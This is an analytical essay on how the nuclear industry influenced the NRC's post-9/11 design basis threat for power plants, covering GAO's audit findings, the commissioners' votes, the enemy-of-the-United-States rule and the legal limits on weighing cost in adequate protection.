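# Industry Influence on the Nuclear Design Basis Threat after 9/11, and the Risk of Capture in Secret Security Baselines

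## What the design basis threat is and how it was revised after 2001

The design basis threat (DBT) officially describes the attackers that a U.S. nuclear power plant must be able to resist, including their number, training, weapons, tactics and any help from insiders. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, writes the DBT and keeps its details secret. The NRC rewrote it after the attacks of September 11, 2001. According to *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, the nuclear industry objected to parts of the draft, and the NRC then dropped or reduced several of them. It is still debatable whether this was undue influence or sensible consultation about what private guards can do. The same question could arise wherever a government sets a secret security standard for private firms with their help, and advanced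 AI developers are a likely next case.

### How a DBT works

A DBT consists of what the NRC calls adversary characteristics. Most describe a ground assault, specifying the number of attackers, their weapons and equipment, and the size of a vehicle bomb. Others cover attack from the water and help from an insider, but none covers attack from the air.

Each licensee (a company with an NRC licence to run a plant) then writes a security plan to stop that attacker, and the NRC has to approve the plan. The licensee hires the guards and pays for the weapons, fences and barriers. The maximum size of the vehicle bomb, which is secret, helps determine how far from the buildings the vehicle barriers must stand. The Government Accountability Office describes one site where the licensee could not produce the engineering documents for that distance. When the licensee measured the distance at the NRC's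 request, it found that the barrier was too close to at least two structures.

The NRC also uses the DBT to test plants' defenses in force-on-force exercises, which are mock attacks. A professional team tries to reach the equipment that real attackers would have to destroy to release radiation. The team may use only the numbers, explosives, weapons and tactics that the DBT allows. By early 2006 the commissioners had approved tests against a stronger attacker, but only for plants that volunteered and had clearly defeated the first two mock attacks.

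The defence is designed and tested against the same assumed attacker, so a weapon that the DBT omits will normally be missing from both the design and the test. The auditors concluded that a plant's ability to defend itself is "essentially limited to how similar such an attack would be to the DBT". A plant would still have some protection against a stronger attack, since guards and walls have some value against any intruder and police and federal agencies are supposed to come to its aid, but the licensee has no obligation to prepare for an attack beyond the DBT.

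The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Approves Changes to the Design Basis Threat and Issues Orders* (2003), the press release that announced the new DBT, described it as the "largest reasonable threat" that a private guard force should have to face under existing law. The DBT was never meant to describe the worst attack terrorists could mount. The phrase combines two different judgments. The first is about what terrorists can do, which is a matter for intelligence analysts, and the second is about how much protection the public may fairly demand of a company, which clearly depends partly on the company's costs and abilities. Most of the later dispute is about whether the NRC kept these judgments separate.

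### Who takes part

Five commissioners head the NRC, and the President designates one of them as chairman. They decide on the DBT by majority vote. Staff in the Threat Assessment Section read intelligence reports and recommend to the commissioners what the DBT should contain. The NRC gathers no intelligence itself and relies on other agencies for it.

In 1999, the threat assessment staff began developing a screening procedure to make their recommendations more consistent. They first set aside any characteristic that is already in the DBT or that a foreign army would be more likely to use than a terrorist group. For the rest, they ask which groups have used the weapon or tactic, how often, against what sort of target, and whether in a stable country or during a civil war. They also ask how easily someone could buy it. The procedure cannot settle much by itself, because most terrorist attacks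 have taken place abroad and very little intelligence concerns nuclear plants. The staff must therefore judge how relevant a bombing or siege elsewhere is to a U.S. reactor.

The licensees, which ran 103 reactors at 65 sites at the time of the audit, and their trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), have a financial interest in the DBT. NEI put the cost of security improvements after September 11 at more than $1.2 billion by June 2004. In a letter to Time magazine, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2005) gave a figure of roughly $1 billion and added that the guard force had grown from 5,000 to 8,000. Licensees also know things the regulator needs to know, such as how much land a site has and how long a new barrier takes to build, so it makes sense to consult them when writing a DBT.

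The Department of Homeland Security coordinates protection outside the plant's fence. The Department of Energy has DBTs for its own nuclear sites, and critics often compare them with the NRC's. Meserve (2003), then the NRC's chairman, argued in a letter to Representative Edward Markey that the two agencies' DBTs should differ. He wrote that licensees must by law design their defences to the NRC's DBT, whereas the Energy Department's is a planning tool, and that private guards face limits that a government agency mostly does not.

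Licensees can see the detailed DBT because their security has to meet it. The public can read only a general description in federal regulations, which mentions "several" well-trained attackers and a knowledgeable insider. The NRC treats the details as safeguards information, which is unclassified but withheld from the public by law. According to Meserve, the NRC can change the general description only through formal rulemaking, but can change the details without formal rulemaking.

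### The DBT before September 11

The NRC issued its first DBT in the late 1970s, in keeping with a 1967 regulation that excuses plants from defending against an "enemy of the United States". It made few changes over the next two decades, but it added a vehicle bomb after the 1993 World Trade Center bombing and a vehicle intrusion at a nuclear plant the same year.

The best-known account of the old standard comes from three critics who had campaigned for stricter nuclear security. Hirsch, Lochbaum and Lyman (2003) wrote in *The NRC's Dirty Little Secret* that plants had to prepare for no more than three attackers, acting as one team with hand-held automatic rifles, and no more than one insider. These figures do not seem to be in serious dispute, and Time's June 2005 investigation, *Are These Towers Safe?*, gave the same ones. Lyman later wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that the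 limits reflected the conventional view in the 1970s that intelligence agencies would detect any conspiracy of more than a few people, and that terrorists were not willing to die.

On September 11, 2001, nineteen hijackers attacked in four teams, disproving both assumptions. The 9/11 Commission later found that the original plan had included nuclear plants among its targets.

### The revision of 2003

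The NRC began what it called a "top-to-bottom" review of security. As Holt and Andrews (2008), in *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities*, recount, it ordered interim measures in February 2002 and tighter control of access to plants in January 2003. The DBT itself took longer. The main steps were these:

- October 2002: The threat assessment staff reported to the commissioners on vehicle bombs. Meserve's letter dates the paper to October 28 and gives its classification as Secret. It also set out the staff's plans for consulting authorised outsiders.
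- November 2002: A second staff report covered the other adversary characteristics that terrorists might use against a plant.
- January 2003: The staff sent a draft DBT to licensees, NEI, other federal agencies and the governments of affected states. They then held meetings and collected written comments.
- April 2003: The staff gave the commissioners their final recommendations, with a summary of the comments, NEI's estimates of cost and an updated assessment of the threat. Four commissioners were in office, and any change needed three votes. They approved a revised DBT, with some changes of their own.
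- April 29, 2003: The NRC issued the new DBT as an order to all 103 operating plants.
- April 29, 2004: Licensees had to submit new security plans by this date.
- October 29, 2004: Licensees had to have the new defences in place. Eleven sites needed more time, often because the war in Iraq had made bullet-resistant steel scarce.

NRC staff normally finish their analysis of the threat before they ask anyone outside the agency what it would cost to meet it. In early 2003 they did both at once, and the NRC told the auditors that it had chosen to do so for the sake of speed. It had also asked the industry for the kind of comment it received. In a letter to Senator Chuck Hagel that May, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2003) explained that it had specifically sought views on the "public-private threshold", the line between the threats a company must meet and those it may leave to the government.

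The new DBT assumed more attackers, a longer and more refined list of weapons, and a larger vehicle bomb than the old one. The commissioners accepted the staff's figure for the number of attackers, which fell within the size range of most known terrorist cells. According to the Government Accountability Office, the staff had considered a higher figure but rejected it because a larger group would run a greater risk of detection before it could strike. The staff also reasoned that several cells like those of September 11 would not necessarily converge on one plant. Intelligence officials had no information that contradicted this, but they stressed how uncertain it was.

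The number of attackers assumed in the design basis threat is secret. Time reported that it was "less than double the old figure", and INDY Week, a North Carolina newspaper, repeated this in 2006 and gave the old figure as three, which would mean four or five attackers from outside. Physics Today's *Are US reactors vulnerable to terrorists?* relays a watchdog group's estimate of at most six. That does not quite fit, but it came later and may describe a later version. All these figures are far below the nineteen attackers of September 11. David Orrik, who had spent twenty years at the NRC probing plants for weaknesses, told Time that he did not think they could handle an attack of that size. The NRC replied in its letter to the magazine that nuclear plants were the most heavily defended part of the civilian infrastructure. Both could well be right, since a plant can be much harder to attack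 than a dam or a chemical works and still be unready for nineteen attackers.

Congress told the NRC in 2005 to revise the DBT by formal rulemaking, and the NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007) wrote requirements similar to those in the 2003 order into regulation. In January 2009, the staff proposed adding further capabilities to the secret part of the DBT, but the proposal failed on a 2-2 vote, according to news reports cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* (2014). The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a rule proposed in June, keeps the DBT as the foundation of plant security but aims to reduce the burden on licensees, with estimated savings to the industry of $557 million to $1.01 billion over thirty years. The agency promises that protection will remain adequate, but Lyman (2026), in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear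 Security like it's September 10, 2001*, regards the proposal as part of a near-total retreat from the reforms made after the attacks.

### What the auditors concluded

Most public knowledge of how the NRC reached its 2003 decision comes from the Government Accountability Office's March 2006 audit. Christopher Shays, who chaired the House subcommittee on national security, had asked for a review of how the NRC revised the DBT, what the plants did in response, and whether force-on-force exercises had improved. The auditors compared the old DBT with the January draft, the staff's April recommendations and the final text. They also read NEI's written comments and the commissioners' voting records, and interviewed three of the four commissioners who had taken part. They judged the process "generally logical and well defined" and found that the result mostly matched the threat assessment staff's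 first recommendations. But the staff had withdrawn some recommendations after the industry objected, and the auditors said the consultation had "created the appearance" that the DBT was based on what the industry thought feasible, and not on the threat alone. NRC officials answered that the changes came from further analysis of the intelligence and of which defences were reasonable to require. The auditors did not accept that this removed the problem, but said only that the industry "may have inappropriately influenced" the staff's reading of the intelligence. INDY Week went further, reporting that concern over profits appeared to have trumped public safety.

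That more serious charge is regulatory capture, in which an industry acts to steer regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. Proving it would require showing both that the DBT fell short of what the public interest required and that the industry's efforts caused the shortfall.

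## How industry comments changed the staff's draft

The industry had its first chance to influence the DBT between January and April 2003, while the NRC's threat assessment staff were still drafting it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that in those months the staff reduced the vehicle bomb to the size NEI had proposed and removed several weapons NEI had objected to. The staff rejected some of NEI's other requests, including the one with the largest published cost estimate.

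### How the staff screened threats

The staff put each weapon or tactic through their screening procedure. They asked who had used it, distinguishing groups that operate across borders or inside the United States from groups that operate only abroad. They also asked whether the country where it was used had been stable, because they thought terrorists planning an attack in the United States would find it harder to keep their plans secret and supply themselves than terrorists in a country with an insurgency would. They considered the target's security too. Chechen rebels had seized a Moscow theatre in October 2002, but a theatre has much less protection than a nuclear plant, so the attack was weaker evidence of what terrorists might do at a plant. If the results called for it, the staff went back to the intelligence agencies for more information. The Office of Nuclear Security and Incident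 Response, to which the threat assessment staff belonged, then reviewed and endorsed their recommendations.

The staff decided how much weight each attacker could carry by drawing on the experience of colleagues and contractors with security backgrounds, who had to balance load against speed. For boat bombs, they used intelligence on earlier ones and considered how much the boats found near plants could hold. They left out infiltration by air because terrorists had rarely used it against fixed sites.

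None of the screening factors the auditors listed concerns the cost of a defence or the abilities of private guards. The closest is the early step in which the staff set aside anything a foreign army would be more likely to use than a terrorist group, which resembles the 1967 enemy-of-the-United-States rule. So when NEI later argued that some weapons in the draft were typical of an enemy of the United States, the staff had already considered at least a similar question before including those weapons.

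### Analysis and consultation at the same time

Edward McGaffigan, one of the commissioners who voted on the DBT, testified that the commission sent out the staff's draft for comment, unchanged, in the first days of January 2003, and that twelve states replied (House Committee on Government Reform, *Nuclear Security*, 2006). He stressed that the industry did not help write the draft. If that is right, the January text is a fairly clean record of what the staff thought before they heard from the companies, which makes the later changes easier to interpret.

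From February to April, the threat assessment staff received the industry's comments and met its representatives while continuing to read intelligence and revise the draft. The NRC had asked the industry for its views on the public-private threshold, the cost of defending against each adversary characteristic, and how long the work would take. The people deciding whether a weapon was a realistic threat were therefore also hearing what it would cost to defend against it.

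It was normal for the NRC to want this information, because the agency routinely analyses costs and benefits when it writes regulations, including security regulations. McGaffigan also illustrated the risks of not consulting the industry with the interim security measures that the NRC ordered in February 2002 without industry input. Some of the wording was so imprecise that the agency had to issue clarifications later that year. But this example is a much stronger argument for consulting the industry about how to carry out a requirement than for consulting it about what terrorists can do.

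### The contested items

NEI's written comments objected to three parts of the draft: the vehicle bomb, certain weapons, and the active violent insider (an employee who joins the attack and uses force). The auditors reported no objection to the number of attackers. The table follows each contested item from January to April.

| Item | January 2003 draft | NEI's objection and cost estimate | Staff's April 2003 version | Staff's stated reason |
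|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle bomb | A larger bomb than the staff finally recommended (both sizes are secret) | Such a bomb was improbable, the authorities would probably detect it, and some sites lacked the land to keep it far enough away. It was typical of an enemy of the United States. No public cost figure | Cut to the smaller size that NEI had proposed | Terrorists had rarely used bombs as large as the draft's, and including one would not be reasonable or practical |
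| Weapons | A longer list than before | One weapon would make existing protective equipment obsolete. Another would cost $1 million to $7 million per site at first, plus up to $2 million a year. The weapons were typical of an enemy of the United States | Several dropped, but one that NEI opposed kept | Dropped weapons: attackers had rarely used them in armed assaults, or terrorists had seldom used them although they were easy to get. Kept weapon: terrorists had used it widely since the 1970s |
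| Active violent insider | Included | Companies had already tightened their checks on employees and could find no cost-effective defence. $2 million to $8 million per site for equipment, plus $5 million a year for personnel | Kept | No public reason |

The vehicle bomb is the clearest case of the staff adopting NEI's position. Only one of NEI's arguments, that such a bomb was improbable, was purely about terrorists. The shortage of land affected only some plants. It might have justified exempting those sites, as one commissioner later suggested, but it does not explain why the others should also prepare for a smaller bomb. The staff said that terrorists had rarely used such large bombs, which is a finding about the threat, but also that including one would not be reasonable or practical, which is a judgment about what to ask of the plants.

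Officials at the NRC and the Department of Energy told the auditors that the reduced vehicle bomb in the final DBT was still larger than most used in terrorist attacks. But the exceptions matter because a DBT is supposed to cover more than the typical attack. The bomb that destroyed the federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995 was equivalent to 4,800 pounds of TNT, and the bomb used against American military housing in Saudi Arabia in 1996 was one of the largest ever detonated. Because the figures are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether the staff's reduction left plants unprepared for bombs of that size.

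It is also unclear why the staff chose exactly the size that NEI had proposed. The staff had considered a range of sizes, and NEI may have picked one of the lower figures that past attacks would support. The staff may instead have taken NEI's figure and then found a justification for it. The public evidence fits both explanations.

The case for dropping the weapons rested more on the screening factors, which included how often terrorists had used a weapon and how available it was. But the staff acknowledged that some of the weapons were widely available and used by violent criminals in the United States. They had to decide which factor should count for more, and the screening process does not seem to have set the weights in advance.

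In a footnote, the Government Accountability Office adds that the staff recommended some of the same weapons for the separate DBT for licensed facilities that store material usable in a nuclear bomb. So the staff did not think these weapons were beyond the reach of terrorists. The NRC said it treated the two kinds of site differently because thieves would have to fight their way out as well as in, and would therefore need greater capabilities, and because the theft of bomb material could do far more harm than sabotage at a power plant. Only the first of these reasons concerns the threat. The greater harm is a good reason to require more protection at some sites than at others, but it is not evidence that people attacking a power plant would come without these weapons.

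Accounts of this stage differ over who made which cut. Jim Wells, who presented the audit to the House Committee on Government Reform, said the staff had lowered their recommendations in four of the five main categories and raised them in none. The published audit records staff cuts in only two, the vehicle bomb and the weapons. Wells may have been counting the commissioners' later changes, which reduced the weight each attacker could carry and weakened the requirement about insiders, or the classified audit may include staff changes that the public version omits. *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian*, given for the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, wrongly blames the commissioners for the smaller truck bomb, when they had only accepted the staff's figure. The distinction matters because commissioners are entitled to decide that a real threat is too much to ask a company to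 meet, but if the staff make that decision first, the commissioners may mistake it for a finding about the terrorist threat.

### What the items would have cost

NEI gave its estimates per site. Multiplying them by the 65 sites gives a rough idea of what was at stake for the industry:

- For the weapon with a published estimate, the initial cost would have been $65 million to $455 million, followed by up to $130 million a year.
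- For the active violent insider, equipment would have cost $130 million to $520 million, and extra personnel $325 million a year.

The calculation treats all sites as equal, but they differ in size, terrain and number of reactors, and probably not all of them would have reached the top of NEI's range. The public figures also cover only one of the several weapons NEI objected to, so defending against all of them would have cost more.

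The initial cost of the one weapon would have been 5 to 38 percent of the $1.2 billion that NEI said the industry had spent on security by June 2004. The extra personnel to guard against an insider would have cost more than $1.2 billion in less than four years. The comparison is loose because the $1.2 billion comes from NEI's own survey of plants and covers all their security work since the attacks, including the measures that the NRC ordered in 2002.

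NEI had an obvious reason to estimate high, and there is no public sign that anyone independently checked its figures. Still, they do not look absurd beside what companies spent. Exelon, the largest owner of nuclear plants with 17 reactors, told the same 2006 hearing that it had spent $140 million on physical improvements. Its yearly security costs had risen from about $44 million in 2001 to an expected $90 million in 2006. The industry's view that defending against these weapons would be prohibitively expensive is harder to accept. According to GAO's written testimony, *Nuclear Power* (2006), one licensee reported spending $37 million on a single site after it did badly in a mock attack. That is more than five times NEI's highest estimate of the initial cost of defending against the weapon.

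Cost does not predict the staff's decisions very well. They kept the insider, although NEI estimated a higher cost for it than for the weapon, both at first and in later years. The auditors did not disclose whether the staff dropped the weapon with the published estimate, so even the apparent link between that estimate and a deletion is uncertain.

### Whether the comments caused the changes

NRC officials attributed the changes to further analysis of the intelligence and of which defences were reasonable. They described a series of internal reviews involving the threat assessment staff and more senior officials. The head of the threat assessment staff told the auditors that the NRC had not made changes based solely on industry views. This careful denial leaves open the possibility that industry views played a part.

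The auditors concluded that the staff had made changes recommended by the industry "even though the intelligence information had not changed". This does not quite contradict the NRC, because analysts can reread the same reports and come to a different view, but it makes the NRC's explanation less convincing. If no new intelligence had arrived, something else must have led the staff to look again at these particular items, and NEI's comments are the obvious candidate. The staff had written a paper on vehicle bombs only three months before the draft went out, so NEI probably had little to teach them about the history of such attacks, though it could teach them a good deal about fences, land and budgets.

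The NRC's appeal to reasonableness creates a bigger problem for the agency than its appeal to the intelligence. The auditors agreed that the commissioners could properly consider what was reasonable for a private guard force, and could take the industry's views into account. But the threat assessment staff's job was to advise on what terrorists could do. If the staff removed items partly because the defences would be unreasonable, their April recommendations already allowed for what the plants could manage. This follows from the NRC's own explanation, whatever the staff's motives were.

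At the April 2006 hearing, Shays, the subcommittee's chairman, argued that a threat is just as real when a plant cannot afford to meet it, and that a plant which could not be defended against a realistic attack should perhaps close. Commissioner Jeffrey Merrifield answered that the law makes the companies responsible for defending the plants, so it would be wrong to write a DBT "in a vacuum", without knowing what it would cost them or how it would affect their operations. Both positions are reasonable, and they are compatible if different people assess the threat and consider the cost, but in early 2003 the same people did both.

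GAO's report found only an opportunity for industry influence and the appearance of it, and Wells was even more cautious under oath. He told the House Committee on Government Reform that the auditors had "no evidence to support undue influence by the industry" and had not judged whether the decisions were correct. Nobody had asked them to make that judgment. The same afternoon, Brian told the subcommittee that the audit detailed the nuclear industry's "inappropriate influence".

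GAO had good reasons to be cautious. The drafts and NEI's comments show that the changes came after the objections and matched several of them, but they don't show why the staff made them. State and federal agencies also commented, and some of them may have made the same points, but their comments are not public. The evidence about terrorism was also thin enough that a competent analyst could honestly have arrived at either the January list or the April one. To establish motive, the auditors would have needed something like a memo in which a staff member admitted to reinterpreting the intelligence to suit the companies, and they reported no such evidence.

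The auditors describe the staff as agreeing with NEI about the vehicle bomb after reviewing its comments, so it is fairly clear that the comments had some influence, even without evidence that it was undue. Whether it was improper depends on what changed the staff's minds. They were right to change them if NEI pointed out a real weakness in their reasoning, but if it mainly persuaded them that defending against the bomb would be too much trouble for the plants, they let a policy argument into the threat assessment.

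The items that the staff kept are the best evidence that NEI did not simply get its way. The staff refused to drop a weapon that terrorists had used around the world for thirty years, and they kept the insider despite the cost. They seem to have resisted NEI where the evidence was strong and given way where it was weak. Honest analysts would do the same, because a good objection does the most damage to a weak case. But industry influence would produce much the same pattern, since it is easiest to favor a company when the evidence is uncertain. The retained items therefore show that the staff did not take orders from the industry, though the staff may still have favored it in close cases.

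The direction of the changes is slightly stronger evidence. According to Wells, none of the main categories became stricter between January and April, though a fresh review of the intelligence might be expected to find at least one item that the January draft had underestimated. However, agencies often start with a broad draft and trim it, and companies that have to pay for security rarely ask for more of it. Their comments can therefore make a draft less strict even if the staff judge each one fairly.

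The commissioners seem to have tested the staff's reasons less than they could have. Nils Diaz, a commissioner in 2003 and the NRC's chairman by 2006, testified that the commissioners had seen both the January draft and the April recommendations and had questioned the staff in private. When Shays asked whether he had asked the staff why they recommended a reduction, Diaz said he did not remember asking why, but had "questioned the changes".

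### Separating the analysts from the industry

GAO's first recommendation was that the NRC have an office other than its threat assessment staff collect comments on the DBT. The staff would then assess the threat without dealing with the industry, and the commissioners would receive the staff's analysis and the industry's comments separately and weigh them against each other. The NRC's threat assessment staff and officials at other intelligence agencies told the auditors that they supported separating intelligence analysis from jobs such as gathering comments.

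The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2006) replied in February, in a letter from its executive director for operations, Luis Reyes. Reyes defended the overlap between drafting and consultation as a deliberate choice to save time, and wrote that the agency had since returned to drafting before consulting. Speed is a fair reason for doing both at once, but it does not explain why the same people had to do both, since another branch could have collected the comments during the same months. The NRC may have had too few people with the right knowledge and clearances, but Reyes did not argue this.

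The auditors did not think returning to the old sequence was enough. The threat assessment staff review the threat every six months, so comments made after one assessment still come before the next. Analysts who meet the companies in between will still know what the companies want. Diaz nevertheless told the April hearing that the change had "fully addressed GAO's concern".

Two months later, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2006) went further. In a June 4 letter to congressional leaders, it accepted the recommendation and reported having already put it into effect. The threat assessment staff, by then renamed the Intelligence Liaison and Threat Assessment Branch, would not be responsible for collecting comments on a proposed DBT until they had given senior managers an initial assessment. Another branch of the same office, chosen according to the issue, would evaluate the comments first.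 The Government Accountability Office lists the recommendation as closed and implemented.

This met the wording of the recommendation, but the separation is weaker than it might sound. Both branches belong to the Office of Nuclear Security and Incident Response, whose managers review the threat recommendations before they reach the commissioners. A manager who has read the industry's comments could still ask the analysts to reconsider an expensive item. The restriction also lasts only until the initial assessment is finished, and in 2003 the changes at issue came after the staff had finished a first draft. The new arrangement does ensure that the analysts commit to a view before they hear from the industry, which is useful as long as someone keeps the initial assessment and compares it with the final one.

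Separating the staff's recommendation from the industry's objections, as GAO proposed, would probably have made the most difference in 2003 to the vehicle bomb. The staff would presumably have recommended the larger bomb, and the commissioners would have read NEI's objections in a separate paper. The commissioners might well have chosen the smaller bomb anyway, but they would have had to overrule their own staff and vote on the choice as a decision about how much to ask of the companies. Instead, the staff recommended the smaller bomb, and a commissioner who wanted the larger one had to find a majority willing to reject the staff's advice.

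Moving the comments to another branch cannot stop analysts from anticipating the reaction. Analysts who have seen a large bomb and several weapons removed from one draft will have a fair idea of what the industry and the commissioners will accept, and they may leave such items out of the next draft before anyone objects. This influence would be very hard to detect because there would be no earlier version to compare. Separation also makes it harder for analysts to get facts they sometimes need about plants, such as whether a certain weapon would make any difference at one. The other branch could send these facts in writing and leave out the cost estimates, which would also create a record of what the analysts had been told.

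Separation also does not bind the commissioners, who can reject the staff's advice. The staff kept one weapon in the draft despite NEI's objection, but the commissioners then voted to remove it and one other.

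## How the commissioners decided what private guards should resist

The four commissioners who voted on the DBT in April 2003 accepted most of the staff's advice, including the number of attackers and the size of the vehicle bomb. But they eased the demands on the plants in three significant ways, by removing two weapons, lowering the weight each attacker could carry, and letting licensees count employee screening as protection against an insider. They never settled how much security they could reasonably require of a private company, and the law forbids them to consider cost when deciding how much protection the public must have.

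### The vote of April 2003

Adding a weapon to the old DBT required three of the four votes, so two doubtful commissioners could presumably block it. The commissioners had their own contacts with intelligence agencies, so they did not rely entirely on the staff to assess the threat.

The staff had made a strong case for the two weapons. According to the Government Accountability Office, the staff reported that one had turned up in weapons caches in the United States, although nobody had yet used it there. The other appeared in captured terrorist training videos and was easy to get. The staff had kept one of the two over NEI's objection because terrorists had used it since the 1970s.

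The memorandum recording the commission's decision gave no reason for removing them. The auditors had to look for reasons in the individual votes, which are secret, and in interviews. They found several:

- One commissioner thought the weapons were typical of an enemy of the United States.
- Another agreed that the threat data showed an increased possibility of their use, but wanted the staff to assess whether a private force could reasonably defend against them.
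- A commissioner on the losing side wanted both weapons in the DBT, along with others that the staff had not recommended. He told the auditors that he supported one of them because he considered the defence affordable.

One objection was that defending against a weapon belonging to an enemy of the United States is the government's job, which no further study of the plants would change. The other commissioner was only asking for more information. The commission did order a study of one weapon, covering the defences it would require, the changes to plants' protective strategies and the cost, but only after removing the weapon.

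The NRC could instead have included the weapon and given the plants longer to prepare. The Department of Energy's DBT for sabotage at its own sites includes several weapons that the NRC's omits, and the department gave those sites until October 2006 to comply fully, two years longer than the NRC gave its licensees. This suggests that a regulator can respond to a heavy burden by setting a later deadline instead of weakening the requirement. It does not prove that the NRC should have included the same weapons, because the department's sites are not commercial plants.

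The cut in carrying weight is harder to explain as a decision about private guards. The three commissioners who supported it all wrote that the staff's figure needed further study, for example to find out whether a heavier load would slow the attackers down, which is a question about the attackers. The staff had already balanced load against speed when they chose their figure, so the commissioners were replacing the staff's assessment of the threat with their own before the study they thought necessary. They may have been right, since the staff's figure rested on professional judgment. But the auditors classed all the commissioners' changes as policy judgments about what a private force can reasonably resist, and this change does not seem to fit that description.

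The commissioners kept the staff's wording on insiders, which covered both active and passive help, but added that a human reliability programme could make an active insider less likely. The programme had to include background checks, substance abuse testing, psychological evaluations, a yearly review by supervisors and periodic reinvestigation. The commissioners told the auditors that they had relied partly on the NRC's long-standing assumption that such programmes work, and partly on greater alertness in the communities around plants. NEI had made a similar argument about the industry's tighter checks on employees. Screening probably reduces the risk, but it does not protect against someone who passes it, so it cannot fully replace guards and locks that could stop an insider in the act.

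### The enemy-of-the-United-States rule

The commissioners had two grounds for leaving out a threat that the staff considered real. The older one is a 1967 regulation that exempts plants from defending against an enemy of the United States, "whether a foreign government or other person". The NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, adopted it amid fears that Cuba might attack reactors in Florida.

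*Public Citizen v. NRC* (Hall 2009), an opinion of the federal appeals court in California, recounts how courts and the NRC have since interpreted the regulation. A court upheld it in 1968, accepting that designing reactors to withstand every modern weapon was impracticable and that the whole nation should share the risk of enemy attack. When the NRC added a vehicle bomb to the DBT in 1994, the industry argued that the regulation exempted it from preparing for one. The NRC disagreed because a vehicle barrier is far more practical than a defense against missiles. By then the regulation's scope seems to have depended less on who the attacker was than on whether a plant could defend against the attack.

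Under that interpretation, the regulation is a weak reason for excluding a weapon that terrorists had used around the world for thirty years. The staff had also screened out anything more typical of a foreign army and kept both weapons. The commissioner who cited the regulation may have made a better argument in the secret part of the voting record, but the public account does not include one.

The commissioners knew that the term needed defining. In the 2003 decision, they told the NRC's general counsel to write a paper for their approval on how to decide whether a feature of an attack was characteristic of an enemy of the United States. The lawyers later told the auditors they had produced an analysis, but not a decision paper for the commissioners to approve. The auditors found no agreed definition of the term.

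The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) narrowed the role of the 1967 regulation on enemy attacks when it rewrote the DBT as a formal rule in 2007. It explained that the DBT describes a range of capabilities, regardless of the attackers' identity, nationality or sponsor. An attack can therefore exceed the DBT without coming from an enemy of the United States. With this explanation, the NRC rejected the industry's argument that any strengthening of the DBT would breach the 1967 regulation. Hall added that the NRC no longer has the very broad freedom to ignore enemy attack that the court allowed in 1968, because it has since made DBTs part of its duty to protect the public and Congress has told it to consider terrorist threats.

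### The private-force standard

The other ground is that a plant must resist only what a private security force can reasonably be expected to resist. This standard is partly sound, since it would make little sense to require a defence that the guards could not lawfully carry out. In the 2007 rule, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission pointed out that guards can generally use only weapons available to civilians. A 2005 law allowed the commission to authorise stronger ones, but only the military and the police may use the most powerful. For a similar reason, the commissioners agreed in 2003 that plants need not "defeat" an attack, which might require offensive tactics that private guards may not use. Plants must instead prevent attackers from destroying or disabling vital equipment.

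The standard also assumes that the government will deal with what the plants cannot. The NRC can name the agencies responsible for preventing attacks from the air, including those that screen passengers and the military command that defends North American airspace. Who was supposed to deal with the two weapons is much less clear. The commissioners told the staff to keep working with the Department of Homeland Security and other authorities on attacks beyond the DBT, but the public audit does not identify any agency that agreed to stop attackers with these weapons. Police would presumably respond, but they might arrive too late, and force-on-force exercises do not directly test their response.

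Several commenters on the 2007 rule asked the NRC to state where the companies' responsibility ends and the government's begins. The NRC answered that a fixed boundary was "neither possible nor desirable", and that it was better to coordinate everyone's response. This is sensible during an attack, when guards and police should not hold back over jurisdiction. It is less persuasive for planning. A company does not have to buy defences against threats beyond the baseline, so someone else needs to know that they are responsible for providing them.

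Commenters also suggested that federal forces should take over if private guards were not enough. The NRC replied that it had no power to arrange this and thought it unwise. It estimated that a federal guard force would need more than 7,000 new employees and might well cost the government more than an extra $1 billion a year. It also feared confusion in an emergency if plant staff and guards answered to different employers. These objections are serious, but without a federal force the public relies on private guards even for some threats that the NRC considers too much for them.

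### The law on cost

Most limits on what a private force can do depend partly on money, since a company can hire more guards, install thicker armour or buy neighbouring land. When a commissioner decides that it is unreasonable to expect such a step, its cost is likely to be part of the reason, even if the commissioner doesn't mention it.

The law allows the NRC to consider cost for some purposes but not others. The main authority is *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Mikva, 1987), an opinion for the federal appeals court in Washington. The case concerned backfits, which are changes the NRC orders at plants it has already licensed. A 1985 rule required the benefits of a backfit to justify its costs. The rule exempted changes needed to meet existing safety standards, but the NRC intended to weigh costs when it set new standards.

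Mikva held that the Atomic Energy Act creates two tiers of protection. The NRC must ensure "adequate protection" of public health and safety, and it may not consider economic costs when defining that standard or enforcing it at a particular plant. Adequate protection does not mean zero risk, so the NRC may also order further improvements, and for these it may weigh costs against benefits. The court struck down the 1985 rule because it would have let cost affect the definition of adequate protection.

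Mikva argued mainly that the statute's command mentions only health and safety, although Congress had asked for cost-benefit analysis in other laws. He also quoted a 1973 decision in which the agency itself had reasoned that the country's need for a nuclear plant does not make the plant safer.

Judge Williams declined to join this part of the opinion. He called it an "extended dictum", meaning that the court did not need it to decide the case, because both sides already agreed on the point. His objection has had little practical effect. The NRC issued an amended rule in 1988 that excludes economic costs from any decision that defines or ensures adequate protection. ELR's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1989) reports that the appeals court upheld the rule the following year. In 2007 the NRC again accepted that it could not consider economic factors in setting the level of adequate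 protection.

The NRC treats the DBT as part of adequate protection. If adequate protection required defending against one of the two weapons, no commissioner could lawfully leave that weapon out of the DBT because the defence was too expensive. A commissioner could still leave it out by deciding that the public was adequately protected without that defence. Courts have let the NRC define adequate protection case by case, without a formula, so an outsider would find it very hard to tell whether a commissioner had excluded a weapon because the defence was unnecessary or because it cost too much.

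The commissioner who supported one weapon because the defence was affordable came closest to discussing cost openly. By that reasoning, a high cost would presumably have been a reason to exclude a weapon. The auditors also found that commissioners had emphasised different factors, "such as cost or practicality of defensive measures", and the papers that the staff gave them included NEI's estimates. This does not prove that the commissioners broke the law, because some of them may have regarded the two weapons as beyond adequate protection, in which case they could consider cost. The auditors do not report that the commission said which tier the weapons belonged to.

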